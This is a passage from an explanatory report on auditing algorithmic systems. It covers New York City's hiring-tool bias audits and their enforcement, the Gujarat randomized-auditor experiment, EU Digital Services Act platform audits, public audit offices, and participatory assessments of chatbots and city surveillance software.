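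Real data could also be difficult to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools with identical figures. The audits may have pooled data from several employers, but a reader can't tell how much of it came from the company they hope to work for. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula, so auditors had interpreted it differently. Some employers also replaced their 2023 audit with the 2024 one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

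Companies still made bold claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but its public report omitted the number of applicants in each group and whether any demographic data were missing. Even an applicant who understood all this could not tell whether a tool's ratio of 0.75 was better or worse than that of human recruiters, because no employer has to audit its recruiters.

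### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt, who work for the bias auditor DCI Consulting, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the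 city's technology office.

The 17 potential violations are unconfirmed. The department took its 32 companies from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Every company on those lists had made some effort to comply by posting something, so the review did not cover employers that published no audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to receive such evidence if most complaints never reached it. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know that it scored them.

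The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to fix the complaints process, check that employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools when it investigates. It refused to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to investigate all 17 possible violations.

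Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively or demand documents, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement. The department answered that it relies on complaints because it lacks resources, which supports the Comptroller's reading. The department may still be unable to force employers to hand over documents.

### How lobbying narrowed the scope

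Wright and colleagues surveyed the companies in their sample, and 23 of the 26 that responded said the law didn't apply to them. Some of them may have been right, because the city narrowed the definition of a covered tool while it was writing the rules.

*Auditing Work* draws on interviews that researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society conducted with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Interviewees who had followed the drafting said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of the tools the law covers. The researchers also read the 46 public comments on the last draft. Civil society groups wanted to remove the words "substantially assist" because they expected employers to use the phrase to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the phrase, and the city kept it. One hiring platform proposed replacing the independent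 auditor with an internal team. Labour unions were poorly represented among the commenters.

Industry did not get every change it asked for. An October 2022 public comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* urged the city to delete "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition, but both terms remained. The "substantially assist" test matters more, because it depends on how an employer describes its own decisions. One interviewee explained the loophole: "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something".

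The two reports on the interviews give different reasons why the law doesn't cover vendors. In *Code & conduct*, Groves writes that the original plan would have made vendors responsible for audits, and attributes the change to lobbying. *Auditing Work* gives the city's limited jurisdiction as the main reason, because most vendors are based elsewhere. Both could be true, since companies that opposed the duty would have found jurisdiction a convenient argument. The law instead made employers responsible for testing products whose data they often don't control.

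### Why employers and auditors say so few audits appear

Many employers that accept that the law applies to them fear the result of an audit. An interviewee who had worked for a vendor said "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight", because a published ratio could become evidence in a lawsuit. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Auditors also told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below the four-fifths line, which would help explain why the published results look so good.

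Wright and colleagues argue that a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to risk the city's fine, because a discrimination case could cost far more. The settlement they cite, over software that automatically rejected older applicants, was for $365,000, which is less than the maximum fine for a year. But the comparison also depends on how likely each penalty is. Some clients told their auditors they would wait to see whether the city enforced the law.

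Auditors also struggled to get data. Vendors held much of it and cited trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements as reasons not to share it, and one auditor described having to be "aggressive" with them. Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and argued that they therefore couldn't be biased. Others guessed the missing data, including one company that assumed an even split between the sexes because the US population is about half female. Auditors reported that some in the field inferred race and sex from names, although the rules forbid it. One auditor pointed out that a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results".

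These interviews explain employers' motives but can't show how common each one is. There were few interviewees, and many of them sell audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Interviewees also said that, for some clients, the audit gathered information about a hiring system in one document for the first time, and staff outside the technical team began to question how the company used AI. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs. That may have protected applicants from a biased tool, or returned them to recruiters who were no fairer.

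### Repairing the metric, the scope and the enforcement

The researchers and the Comptroller have proposed fixes for most of these problems. The proposals address which numbers an audit reports, which employers are covered, and what happens to those that don't comply.

| Where the fault lies | Fault | Proposed repair | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | The median is not the employer's cut-off | Report gaps at every point in the range of scores | Gerchick and colleagues |
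| Metric | Unknown applicants drop out of the ratios | Publish bounds, and the selection rate of the unknown applicants | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Metric | Audits cover only sex and race | Add disability, age and pregnancy | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Metric | No result counts as a failure | Set a minimum impact ratio | Wright and colleagues |
| Scope | Employers can declare themselves exempt | Cover every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it | Wright and colleagues |
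| Scope | Vendors can withhold data | Oblige companies to give auditors the data they need | Groves |
| Enforcement | Nobody has a full list of audits | Make employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool | Gerchick and colleagues |
| Enforcement | The city waits for complaints | Search for violations using research and other agencies' cases | State Comptroller |

Setting a minimum ratio, the most obvious fix, could make matters worse on its own. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 already has a reason to call its tool exempt or hide the audit, and would have a stronger one if the result meant giving up the tool. The city would also have to decide which ratio counts when data are missing. Using the published figure might reward employers for collecting less information about their applicants, while using the lower bound would fail fair tools whenever enough applicants declined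 to state their race.

The first changes should therefore be a wider definition of the tools covered and compulsory registration. An employer's silence would then be easier to interpret, because an employer that ranked applicants by computer without registering would be breaking the law. Employers for whom a score is a minor factor would bear part of the cost, and vendors already complained that the earlier drafts were too broad. Pooled audits could reduce that cost, but only if each employer also published the results for its own applicants.

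Most of these changes would need new rules or a new law, but the department could adopt the Comptroller's proposal under the current law, starting with employers whose vendors advertise automated ranking. It would only need to ask each employer how much weight it gives the score, not prove discrimination.

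## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Even if New York City widened its law and made employers register their audits, employers or their vendors would still choose and pay the auditor. The city bars auditors with a financial interest in the client, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again also has a reason to please the client. Laws often describe auditors hired by their clients as independent or third-party, although they are second-party auditors.

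If the vendor of the benefits program pays €50,000 a year for an audit, an auditor who expects to keep the client for four more years risks €200,000 in future fees by writing a critical report. The vendor doesn't have to ask anyone to lie, because it can collect proposals from several auditors and pick one whose plan leaves out single parents.

Evidence from other industries suggests that an auditor's relationship with the client can affect the audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that car owners who can choose their own inspectors prefer lenient ones and are less likely to return to a station that fails their vehicle. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Financial auditors tended to do worse work when the client seemed willing to buy other services from them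 later. Audits of hiring software have had similar problems with scope. Pymetrics helped frame the questions in its own audit, and HireVue's audit covered the documentation of a single assessment but did not independently test the company's data or models.

Most of these studies compare auditors who already worked under different conditions, so other differences between the auditors could explain part of their results. An experiment in India came closer to isolating the effect of the incentives.

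### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator certified auditors every two years and could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and often paid less for an audit than the required measurements cost.

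*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. To learn the true pollution levels, they sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat auditors' measurements at the same outlets, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The table gives the main differences, with results from the end of the second year.

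| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) | A central pool, 45,000 rupees ($900) on average |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew of | A random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the repeat checks |
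| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings that auditors falsely put within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors often placed readings just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. For particles in smoke, 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit. Repeat checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

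Some audit firms worked under both the old and the new rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Because the same firms did both sets of audits, better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the difference.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that ran the project, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also enlarged the average difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most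 extreme readings.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the plants that cut their pollution were the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10% of cases.

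Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still make up the readings if there were no repeat checks, and could still profit from a reputation for leniency if there were checks but no random assignment. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

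In 2015 Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state. According to J-PAL, software assigns auditors at random, so neither the regulator nor the auditor has a say, and the plants pay a fixed price.

### Where an algorithm has no chimney

The college staff could check an auditor's reading by measuring smoke from the same chimney with the same equipment. No instrument measures how unfair a benefits program is, but some of an auditor's figures can still be checked. A second auditor with the same investigation files should count the same number of honest households, and anyone with the applicants' records could recalculate an impact ratio under New York's law. A regulator could check a random fifth of such figures, as the colleges did.

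Repeat checks work less well for questions of judgement. If one auditor thinks a vendor considered the risk of eviction carefully enough and another disagrees, they may both be honest. Paying auditors more when they agree would encourage them to guess each other's opinions.

Random assignment and fixed fees are easier to transfer to algorithm audits because they don't require a true reading to check the auditor's result against. But random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors who would do the work differently. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas only a handful can examine a platform with hundreds of millions of users. An auditor may also need months to learn how the system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive, and they caution that their results may not hold in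 other industries.

Gujarat also had legal limits and a regulator willing to enforce them. New York's audit law has no pass mark, so more honest auditors there would improve the information but might not change any employer's behaviour.

### How the EU's largest platforms hire their auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act uses hired auditors on a much larger scale. Article 34 requires the large platforms and search engines it covers to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Article 35 requires the companies to reduce the risks they find.

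Article 37 then requires an outside audit every year. In its response to one such audit, Google (2025) explains that the company pays for the audit and that the auditor's opinion on each obligation can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long an auditor can serve one company, but the company chooses the auditor. The company must publish its risk assessment, the audit and its response to the auditor's recommendations.

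EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits (Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025)). EY alone audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. When the first reports appeared in November 2024, the European Commission called their publication a step towards "a new era of transparency and accountability" (Agence Europe's *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports* (2024)).

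KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the audit opinions from the first two rounds. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in how people see them.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
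| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Most services received a negative overall opinion even though auditors failed them on few obligations, so the overall opinion is a poor guide to a service's compliance. The opinions on single obligations are more useful, and KPMG reads them as showing steady improvement. But the percentages for each round exclude cases in which auditors declined to give an opinion. If an auditor gives a negative opinion one year and declines to give one the next, the figures improve even if the platform has changed nothing. The second round also included four services that were new to the scheme. Two services that should have reported, Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no audit by December 2025.

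### What the auditors declined to judge

In the first round of DSA audits, auditors gave no opinion on the main risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the European Commission was investigating those companies. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no opinion for Facebook. EY said the Commission might hold significant evidence that EY hadn't seen. The European Contact Group, an industry group that includes the large audit firms, had recommended this approach.

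When a regulator is investigating a company, an auditor can still give an opinion on the evidence available and explain what might change it. An auditor who says the company complies could mislead the public and face a lawsuit if the regulator soon proves otherwise. But Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows auditors to skip an obligation under investigation, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Skipping these obligations also means that the public learns least from the audit where a regulator already suspects a problem. Investigations can last for years, and Albert could find no Commission statement on whether it accepts the practice.

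When auditors did judge an obligation, they often let the platform decide what the law meant. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". The Act requires platforms to act "promptly" and to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content, and EY tested Facebook against the company's own definitions of such words. The Act also gives users the right to a feed that isn't based on their personal profile. Campaigners complained that when users chose such a feed on Facebook or Instagram, the choice did not last and they had to make it again. Holznagel notes that EY did not mention this as a problem, because it had never set out what an effective choice would require.

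Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a process for assessing risks. EY looked at how YouTube scored the probability and severity of each risk, but its report doesn't show that it questioned the scores. The large firms also didn't vouch for the algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY wrote "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" about the algorithms' design, operation and monitoring. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. EY did inspect YouTube's code to confirm that the main factors in its recommendations matched the published description, but that is a much narrower test than finding out how the recommendations affect people.

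Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined all nineteen first-round reports and found significant problems even in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data, which is a simpler task than judging a risk to an election.

### X replaces a critical auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter) and isn't one of the Big Four, was the only auditor to break with its peers. It judged whether X had met its risk duties despite an open investigation, and gave negative opinions on two of them. It reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X told FTI it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but didn't produce the assessment. FTI also objected to X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI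 thought the posts that stayed up could also be a source of risk.

X declined to follow these recommendations. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the duties were unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation. By KPMG's count, X received no negative opinions on individual obligations that year.

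Albert describes the change as X "hitting the reset button", but nobody outside the company can be sure why it changed auditors. A new auditor can bring a fresh view, and some EU rules require companies to rotate their financial auditors. AliExpress changed auditors too. The weakness is in the Act, which let X replace FTI without giving anyone a convincing reason. If a regulator had assigned FTI for three years, X could still have disputed the findings, but the same auditor would have returned to follow up on them.

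Random assignment alone wouldn't have solved the problem. If most eligible firms follow the same guidance, a lottery among them would usually produce another report with no opinion. The Commission would also have to tell auditors they may not skip obligations under investigation.

### What followed from the first rounds

The platforms' own risk assessments did not clearly improve in the second round either. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change between the two rounds in how platforms dealt with elections and public debate. Some common reference points are now appearing. UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* records that in November 2025 the European board of national regulators published a first overview of the most important systemic risks and ways to reduce them. In Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital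 Services Act*, KPMG staff expect auditors to use new guidelines on protecting children as benchmarks. Under one of these, a platform can't rely on users to state their own age, and an auditor can check whether it does without guessing what the law means.

The third round of reports came out in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, and their publication has built a tool that lets an AI assistant search the reports. The first audits of ChatGPT and the other services added in August 2026 are still to come.

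The Commission bases its penalties on its own findings, not on the audits. According to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026), fines so far total €870 million, of which 86% fell on AliExpress and Temu. The public had learned little from audits about how either company handled risks. AliExpress's first auditor gave no opinion on its main risk duties, and Temu was one of the two services without a published audit in the second round. On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week consultation on how the Act has worked, including what part outside groups should play in enforcing it. Critics could use the consultation to propose a different way of appointing auditors.

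### What paid auditors do well

Private firms have advantages as auditors. In the scheme's first year, three of them completed 17 audits of some of the world's largest companies, covering dozens of legal duties in hundreds of pages. Few regulators could have hired enough engineers and lawyers to do that. A firm with several clients can also use what it learns from one audit in the next, and move staff between them as needed.

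Auditors sometimes give negative opinions on the companies that pay them. In the second round, they did so in 43% of the reports on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they had reported and how to contest the decision. In the first round, X was the only company with a negative opinion on its risk duties. The contrast suggests that auditors will fail a paying client when the test is clear, such as whether a notice arrived on time, but are more cautious when they would have to defend their own reading of a vague law. A regulator can therefore improve paid audits by writing clearer criteria, without changing who pays.

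The reports also contain facts that only an insider could supply. For example, Facebook treats a complaint as handled "without undue delay" if it responds within 72 hours, and it counts a user as frequently posting illegal content once they reach seven infringements in a year. Critics can now argue that these limits are too generous.

A paid auditor can also be blunt. In 2018 Facebook commissioned an audit of its record on civil rights, led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, in 2020, called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But Facebook said it wouldn't make every change the auditors wanted, and nobody could force it to. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu discuss the case in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, and conclude that even an independent and critical audit can be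 used for audit-washing if no standard defines what counts as failure.

Their other example is the regular outside assessments of privacy programs that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires when it settles a case against a company. These assessments measure the company against its own goals. One suggested that Google complied perfectly, although during the same period courts ruled against it in several cases, some of which suggested that it had broken wiretapping laws. Goodman and Trehu argue that every audit scheme should specify who audits, what they examine, for what purpose and by what standard.

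### What people in the field want

*Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people involved in algorithm auditing, of whom 56 had worked on an audit.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Should the law require audits? | 95% yes: 53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all |
| Should the law require disclosure of results? | 82% yes: 42% in full, 39% key figures only |
| Who is responsible for harm, the vendor or its client? | 86% say both |
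| Should one central body regulate audits? | 73% prefer separate bodies for each field |
| Have you recommended changes that the client didn't make? | 80% of auditors say yes |

Auditors' support for disclosure is more telling than their support for compulsory audits, because disclosure would expose their own methods, while compulsory audits bring them work. Yet when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only four provided audit results, and several cited confidentiality agreements. If the law required publication, auditors would no longer have to choose between their support for disclosure and their clients' demands for confidentiality.

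In a survey of respondents mostly from the United States and Europe, formal accreditation of auditors came near the bottom of 13 possible reforms. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised set of methods and tools, so an accrediting body would have had little agreed practice to examine them on, which may explain the low ranking. The survey report nevertheless recommends evaluating auditors formally and perhaps accrediting them.

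### Licences, lawsuits and a board

Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in fields from finance to children's toys, and found accreditation in every one where the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. Accreditation can keep out people who don't know how to calculate a false positive rate, but it can't do much about incentives. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and a licence they could lose, and still invented readings. Getting a licence also takes money and time, which would favour the large accounting firms. A law that let only licensed auditors examine a system could shut out the journalists and researchers who have found many of the worst faults.

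Legal liability is meant to deter careless opinions. If claimants could sue an auditor who had approved the benefits program without opening the investigation files, auditors would open more files. But liability also gives auditors a reason to withhold their opinions, and fear of it seems to have contributed to the missing opinions on European platforms. A liability rule would work better if it protected auditors who gave an honest opinion and explained their evidence, and penalised those who withheld one without good reason. Liability would also raise audit fees, because auditors would need insurance.

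A public oversight board inspects auditors rather than the companies they audit. The United States created one for financial auditors in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting. Raji and colleagues cite research which found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than auditors in countries where it could not inspect. They propose a similar board for AI, which could write standards, discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. It could also make companies change auditors regularly, though the evidence for rotation is mixed, because a new auditor is less attached to the company but also knows less about it.

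A board still lets the client choose its auditor. A regulator can remove that choice by appointing the auditor and collecting a fixed fee, and the best evidence that this can work comes from Gujarat. The regulator then has to estimate a fair fee and keep a list of competent auditors. If the fee is too low, auditors will skip the work, as they did in Gujarat. A regulator close to the industry could pick lenient auditors, which is why Gujarat assigned auditors at random.

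### Auditors who work for the public

Government audit offices don't depend on fees from the organisations they examine, and many have a legal right to see those organisations' records. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a review of nine algorithms used by the Dutch government. Only three met all of the court's basic requirements, which covered governance, data and models, privacy, security and ethics. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where and when crimes are likely to occur. Another agency relied on a supplier's software to assess passport photographs and couldn't establish for itself whether the software worked properly.

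The court could examine each system's model, who was responsible for the system and who could log in to it, and it reported to parliament instead of to the agencies. An auditor hired by one of those agencies might have found the same faults, but the agency could have kept the report private. The nine algorithms the court examined are a small share of those a modern government uses. A national audit office also generally has no right to inspect a private company, and its recommendations don't bind ministers.

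Public auditors can also check other watchdogs, as New York's State Comptroller did with the city's enforcement of its hiring law. But even with secure funding, a public body can lack the staff or the curiosity to run the right test. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers drew attention to the problem, the institute reported in 2019 that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues add that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own test results for medical AI.

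Public offices could repeat some of the private auditors' work instead of replacing them, much as the engineering colleges did. Suppose a country requires audits of 100 benefits programs at €50,000 each, or €5 million in total. A public audit office could pick 20 of these audits at random and recalculate the main figures from the agencies' records. If each check cost €10,000, the total would rise by €200,000, or 4%. The vendors could pay for the audits and the checks through a fixed levy, and a private auditor whose figures repeatedly failed the check would get no more assignments.

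## Giving affected people a part in the assessment

People who live with a system often know things that its records leave out. A public audit office could confirm every figure in the audit of the benefits program without learning that some families had stopped claiming because they feared an investigation. In Canada, visa applicants described delays that officials had hardly considered. Whether such knowledge changes an assessment depends on what the organisation lets them do.

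| Degree of participation | What claimants do in the benefits example | What they can change | What the city still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Read the finished assessment | Their own next step, such as an appeal or a call to a journalist | The whole assessment |
| Being consulted on a draft | Comment before the city adopts the text | Factual errors and missing risks, if officials agree | The scope, the measures and the decision |
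| Helping to choose harms and measures | Decide with officials what to count | What an audit is able to find, for example days without payment | The testing and the decision |
| Running the audit | Collect letters and payment records and analyse them | The questions, the evidence and what becomes public | Its internal records, and whether to act |
| Holding a veto | Vote on whether the city may use the program | Whether the program goes ahead | Whether to redesign it and ask again |

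Rankings like this go back to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder", which separates token consultation from delegated power. *Participatory data stewardship* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021) cites the ladder. A higher degree of participation doesn't guarantee a better result. Claimants could run a careful audit that the city ignores, and a panel with a veto could approve a harmful program if officials didn't give it enough information.

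### Patients between developers and a committee

The Ada Lovelace Institute designed an assessment for the NHS, Britain's public health service, that involves patients before a committee decides whether developers may have data. The NHS was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a collection of medical images for researchers and companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) sets out what a team must do if it wants the images, for example to train a new medical product:

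1. **Reflexive exercise.** The team writes down what its system is for, whom it may affect and what could go wrong.
2. **Participatory workshop.** Patients and members of the public discuss the project's possible benefits and harms.
3. **Data access decision.** The committee reviews the assessment and decides whether to release the images.
4. **Publication.** The assessment goes online in a central place.
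5. **Continuing review.** The team returns to the assessment as the project changes.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022) gives two reasons for the workshop. Patients can identify effects that a small technical team would not think of, and they don't share the team's interest in seeing the project succeed. The patients help identify harms but have no vote. Their comments still carry some weight because the committee holds a veto, and a team that ignores them may not get its data. But the team documents the findings, so the committee would also need a record of the workshop that the developers hadn't written.

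The design drew on a review of earlier schemes and twenty interviews, according to techUK's *AI Leaders Lunchtime Lecture Series*. The platform was still a proposal at the time, so the Institute had no workshop results. Its evidence that such conversations help comes from Thailand, where clinics tried an AI tool that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The tool caused delays where the lighting was poor or the internet connection failed, and the fallback was to refer patients to a hospital. Researchers learned that many patients would struggle to travel that far, which a test of the tool's accuracy would not have revealed. They heard this from clinicians, however, rather than from the patients themselves.

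### Survivors test a chatbot

Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which opened in May 2023, has tried participatory assessments on real systems. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes its work with Kwanele, a South African nonprofit that helps survivors of gender-based violence. Kwanele's staff supported survivors one at a time over WhatsApp but couldn't cover nights or keep up with growing demand, so they developed Zuzi, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to explain how to get legal help or a protection order.

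The lab and its partners assessed Zuzi in two workshops of two hours each between November 2023 and February 2024. The 27 participants included eight social workers and service providers, seven AI researchers and students, six survivors, two police officers and two members of LGBT communities, along with Kwanele staff. In the first workshop, they wrote a story about "T", who experiences violence and turns to the chatbot. They worked out what T might ask, what a good answer would be and what could happen after a bad one. Writing about an invented person let survivors draw on their experience without having to recount it. In the second workshop, they used Zuzi and invented more users and questions to expose its faults.

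Many of their concerns were about the user's home:

- An abuser might check the phone, notice that the survivor was using it more, or delete the conversation.
- Zuzi told users not to share personal details, then asked for their location.
- Advice to talk to someone you trust assumed that the survivor had such a person. Many depend financially on their abuser.
- One participant felt judged by probing questions that resembled a police interrogation.
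- Zuzi often misunderstood slang and missed differences between regional legal systems.

Some participants liked having help without speaking to a counsellor, and one compared Zuzi to an older sister who knew the law. Others doubted that a chatbot should do this work at all.

An ordinary software test could have caught the trouble with slang, but testing Zuzi's answers would not show who else reads the phone. The lab concludes that participants in its first three pilots found risks that technical audits alone would miss (Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*). That is plausible, but the Zuzi report doesn't compare the workshops with a technical audit of the same chatbot or separate the risks survivors raised from those social workers raised.

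Kwanele promised modest changes, such as better definitions of abuse and consent, checks on the services it recommends, and a way for users to report bad answers. It made no formal changes during the assessment. Its team mainly wanted comments that would improve the chatbot's performance, and Data & Society suggest that the team may not have been ready to consider whether to use a chatbot at all.

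### Who gets invited

Kwanele invited people from its own network and held the workshops in English. The workshops included no children, no rural survivors from outside the network and no one without internet access, although many of the scenarios involved children in crisis. Critics of participation often object that participants don't represent everyone affected, and the lab agrees that this was true of its workshops.

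The city in the benefits example could draw names at random from its list of claimants, which would stop officials from inviting only the people they already know. But a small random panel can easily miss a minority. If one in ten households on the list has a single parent, a panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including no single parents. With 60 people that chance falls to 0.2%, but a group that makes up one household in 200 would still have a 74% chance of being left out. The city could fix this by drawing a few names from each group separately, though some people will always decline.

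The lab instead looks for the people most exposed to harm. Data & Society's *Start Here* gives the example of a pavement without dropped kerbs. Wheelchair users notice the problem first, and the solution also helps cyclists and parents with pushchairs. Consulting the most exposed people is a good way to discover harms, but it can't show how common those harms are. To find out how many claimants were afraid of home visits, the city would still need a random survey. The lab recruited through organisations and a university course, so its pilots offer no evidence on whether random selection would have worked better.

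### Consultation as cover

A company can also collect people's worries and use them to sell more. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) covers Zenith, a chatbot that gives tarot readings and relationship advice. A company owned by a private equity firm was developing it for young people. In two online workshops, 28 undergraduates from a San Francisco university tried its personalities and looked for ways to make them fail. They worried that users would become dependent on it, that the company might sell users' conversations, and that it had weak safeguards for users who mentioned self-harm.

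The company treated the workshops as a user test. It kept refining the personalities and planned to unlock new ones over time to keep people using the app, which could deepen the dependency the students had warned about. It could also have told the public that it had consulted the students. It didn't hear from the psychics and life coaches on its other platforms, whose work the chatbot might replace.

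The exercise may still have had some effect inside the company. Zenith's product manager said colleagues had dismissed safeguards in the rush for a return on investment, and that having a professional record of the consequences gave the manager leverage in internal arguments. But Data & Society concludes that such methods have little effect on outcomes unless something compels a company to deal with the findings.

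A duty to respond would be one such mechanism. The city would have to publish whether it accepted each recommendation and why, and who would carry out the accepted ones and by when. Officials could still refuse a recommendation, just as the US Bureau of Land Management granted the permit for Anadarko's gas wells after taking comments. But a council committee or a court could examine a written refusal more easily than a failure to respond. The pilots show what can happen without this duty, but not how well it would work.

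### San José changes course

The lab's best example of a changed decision also involved a newspaper. In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to find out whether cameras and software could help enforce a 72-hour limit on street parking. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle and let companies train their software on the images. The software looked for potholes and blocked bike lanes, but also for tents and vehicles that people lived in. Young and Kneese (2025) recount in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the city's privacy office was already working with the lab to consult community organisations about the project.

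Many residents feared that the city would use the system to punish people who lived in their vehicles. They asked about its purpose, and about rents and waiting lists for shelters. According to the magazine Governing, a city official said the aim was to send outreach teams to the right places, and that the city wasn't sharing the information with police during the pilot. The magazine also reported that the software recognised lived-in motorhomes with about 70% accuracy, but lived-in cars only 10% to 15% of the time. A technical audit would have caught those errors, but correcting them would have made the system better at finding the people the residents wanted to protect.

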